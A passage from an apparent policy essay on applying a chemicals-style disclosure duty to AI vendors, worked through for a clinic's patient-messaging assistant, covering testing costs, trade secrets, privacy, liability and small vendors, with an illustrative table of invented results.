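A disclosure duty for AI needs change notices far more than a chemicals law does. A developer may replace a model several times a year, and the vendor can change the model's behaviour with a new instruction. Ethanol has the same properties in every factory, so a chemical company can assess it once and rely on much of that work for years.

Chemical assessments also have a clear test. The customer estimates how much of the substance reaches workers or the environment, then checks that the amount is below a limit value. Regulators have set no such limit for wrong doses per 1,000 drafts, and the right limit would depend on how many errors nurses catch. A disclosure duty could give the clinics this rate, but they would still have to decide whether it was low enough.

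An AI test result is also much harder to adjust for different conditions. The dye maker may be able to calculate whether better filters make up for a larger amount, but nobody has a formula for converting an error rate in English into one in Portuguese, or for predicting the effect of connecting a model to documents. An and colleagues found that this effect varied widely from model to model.

Finally, the one-tonne exemption makes sense for chemicals because a smaller amount usually means less exposure, but a clinic that handles only 200 messages a month can still miss a heart attack. Raman and colleagues would decide which systems to regulate based on how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, which groups would bear it, and whether people can avoid the system. They also criticise New York City's law on automated hiring tools for exempting tools with human oversight,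 because studies have found that oversight often fails to prevent bias. The same exemption in a wider duty would excuse the clinics' vendor, because a nurse checks every draft.

### Too many settings, and who would pay

Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Suppose a vendor's assistant handles ten tasks in five languages, for four age groups, with and without documents. That makes 400 combinations. If judges reviewed 300 cases for each combination and spent three minutes on each case, they would need 6,000 hours.

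The duty could instead require a separate result for each task, language, age group and document condition. Testing 300 cases for each of these 21 categories would take at most 315 hours, and less in practice because one message can count towards several results. The vendor might then miss a problem that affects only older patients writing in Portuguese. The clinics could ask for a test of that combination by declaring it as one of their uses, much as chemical companies can, and the vendor would test it only if a customer needed it.

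Reports back could take even more work if the rules were careless. Requiring each of 300 clinic groups to review 2,000 messages a quarter would take 120,000 hours a year. Reviewing 200 each would take 12,000 hours and still give the independent body results for 60,000 messages a quarter. At a rate of 0.6%, one group's 200 messages would contain only one or two harmful replies, too few for the group to learn much from its own sample. The pooled sample would contain about 360, including about 18 in Portuguese if each group had the clinics' mix of languages.

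Official estimates don't show what a wider duty would cost. The savings expected from HTI-5 come from much more than the hospital label, and Colorado's budget covers the state's legal work but not developers' tests. A government considering the whole duty would have to estimate the cost of each part, and it could start with the cheaper ones.

### Trade secrets, attackers and privacy

Vendors worry that rivals will read what they disclose. One told Kuehnert and colleagues that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that competitors can use freedom of information requests to obtain documents sent to US public bodies. Another said of its methods, "that's our edge." These are good reasons to keep instructions and training techniques private, but a count of wrong doses reveals neither. A vendor with a high count might lose sales, but disclosure to buyers is partly meant to have that effect.

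A more serious problem is that many vendors don't have the facts because the developer hasn't shared them. The same can happen with hiring software. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) follows the information from a model's developer to the firm that builds the hiring software and then to the personnel department, which may have to explain a rejection to an applicant. If the developer leaves something out, the department may be unable to explain the rejection. The duty therefore has to bind the developer directly, and a vendor that has forwarded a question shouldn't be liable if the developer doesn't answer.

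Attackers could also use some disclosures. A drug dealer could exploit a note that the assistant approves repeat prescriptions for strong painkillers when the request is worded in a certain way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes general descriptions of risk, which companies can often publish safely, from specific weaknesses, which they should first report to those who can fix them. The vendor could tell clinics to phone patients who request these drugs, but it shouldn't send the exact wording to 300 clinic groups and expect all of them to keep it secret.

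Patients have the most to lose from careless reporting. If a clinic group reports that the assistant missed an urgent message from a Portuguese-speaking patient over 80 in March, a neighbour may guess who it was. The independent body could withhold results for groups of fewer than ten people until it had combined a year's data from several clinics, but the smallest patient groups would then wait longest for evidence. Raman and colleagues also warn that recording identity can be unsafe for some people, such as non-citizens. The clinics can report on age and language from their existing records without asking patients anything new.

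Deployers may have business secrets too. A developer that also sells medical products could learn from the reports which of its vendors are growing and in which specialties. Under REACH, a company that wants to keep its use confidential can assess the risk itself instead of describing the use to its supplier, according to HSA's *Downstream Users*, a guide from Ireland's workplace safety regulator. Confidentiality is listed as a reason 44 times in ECHA's figures. An AI duty could offer deployers the same choice but still require them to report serious incidents to the independent body.

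### Liability and unread paper

If a vendor reports 14 wrong doses in 600 drafts, a patient's lawyer could use the report as evidence against the vendor, and against clinics that used the assistant after reading it. Some companies might respond by testing less, so the duty has to require a minimum number of test cases. Lawmakers could also protect incident reports in court, as US law already does for reports to patient safety organisations. Protecting test results would be harder to justify, because a vendor could then sell a product it knew to be dangerous with little fear of a lawsuit.

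The US hospital label failed to attract readers, and any wider duty could have the same problem. In the 2017 chemicals inspections, a third of the safety data sheets supplied came with more than ten exposure scenarios, and ECHA now advises suppliers to send each customer only what is relevant to its use. A vendor could likewise filter its results, so that the clinics would receive one page about patient messages in English and Portuguese. The authority could require deployers to record what they decided after reading the results, even if the decision was "no change". Some clinics would copy the same sentence every time, but auditors could easily spot that.

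### Small vendors and open models

The cost of testing depends little on how many customers a vendor has. If judging costs $60 an hour, 315 hours cost $18,900, or $63 per customer for a vendor with 300 customers. A new vendor with five customers would pay $3,780 per customer. The rule could therefore push small firms out of the market and leave the clinics with fewer vendors. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own proposal and would require less of smaller companies.

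A wrong answer about a dose is just as dangerous when it comes from a small vendor. Lower standards for small firms make sense for harmless tasks, such as replies about parking, but for dose questions it would be better to lower the cost of testing. Clinic associations or a public laboratory could maintain a set of test messages with agreed answers, so that new vendors wouldn't have to write their own. ECHA similarly advises chemical users to look for an assessment by their industry association before doing their own. Whoever maintains the test messages would need to keep them secret and replace them regularly.

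Developers that let anyone download a model's weights often don't know who uses the model, so they can't notify every user of changes or answer each one's questions. They can still publish test results and a list of unsuitable uses with each version. Nobody can silently alter a copy that a vendor has already downloaded. The vendor should carry the remaining duties, since it chose the model and sells the product. A volunteer who uploads a small model and never offers it for medical use shouldn't owe the clinics anything.

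### A first year at the clinics

Under this draft, the clinics, the vendor and the developer might exchange the following in the first year. All the results are invented.

| When | Developer to vendor | Vendor to clinics | Clinics to vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before signing | Results on 1,000 health questions, with and without documents; unsuitable uses | 14 wrong doses in 600 drafts; omitted advice to come in; missed urgent messages by age and language; record fields the assistant reads; four weeks of test access | One page on the setting, including 5% of messages in Portuguese |
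| Month 2 | 15 of 300 dose answers wrong in European Portuguese, against 8 of 300 in English | The developer's results, unedited | A question about the differences between Portuguese in Lisbon and the Azores |
| Every three months | Known faults and fixes | Known faults and fixes in the assistant | Errors found in 200 reviewed messages, and near misses |
| Month 8 | 30 days' notice of a new model, with results before and after | Wrong doses down from 14 to 9 in 600; missed urgent Portuguese messages up from 6 to 10 in 100 | Results of the clinics' own retest |

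The clinics would also send their quarterly counts to the independent body and receive its summary of incidents at other organisations. If they found a case like the "qd" error, they would report it within three days.

The Portuguese result, 15 errors in 300, would improve the clinics' estimate from between one and six wrong drafts a month to about two among their 40 Portuguese dose questions. The clinics would still need to check some of their own messages, because the developer tested the model without the vendor's instructions and probably without patients from the Azores.

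In month 8, the rise from 6 to 10 missed messages could be due to chance, and the new version does better on doses. The notice lets the clinics rerun urgent messages in Portuguese before the update and ask to postpone it if the result is bad. They might otherwise have welcomed the update without checking those messages.

The clinics' table of harms listed 13 missing facts, and the suppliers' documents would provide at least a first answer to five:

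- the error rate on dose questions;
- the rate of missed urgent messages by age and language;
- how often drafts leave out the advice to come in;
- the results in Portuguese;
- the parts of the patient record that the assistant uses.

Only the last of these would apply to the clinics exactly as written, because the other four come from tests on other people's messages.

The clinics would have to find the remaining eight facts themselves. They would need to learn what share of wrong doses their staff catch, how old their medication lists are, how long an unflagged message can wait, and whether reviewers notice missing advice. They would also need to learn which staff can read Portuguese, how many families share an account, how long corrections take, and whether nurses are getting worse at sorting messages unaided.

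These facts can matter more than those the suppliers provide. The update in month 8 would cut the wrong doses in drafts from about 19 a month to 12. But if nurses caught only a quarter of those errors, 9 patients a month would receive a wrong answer, nearly twice as many as with the old version and nurses who caught three-quarters.
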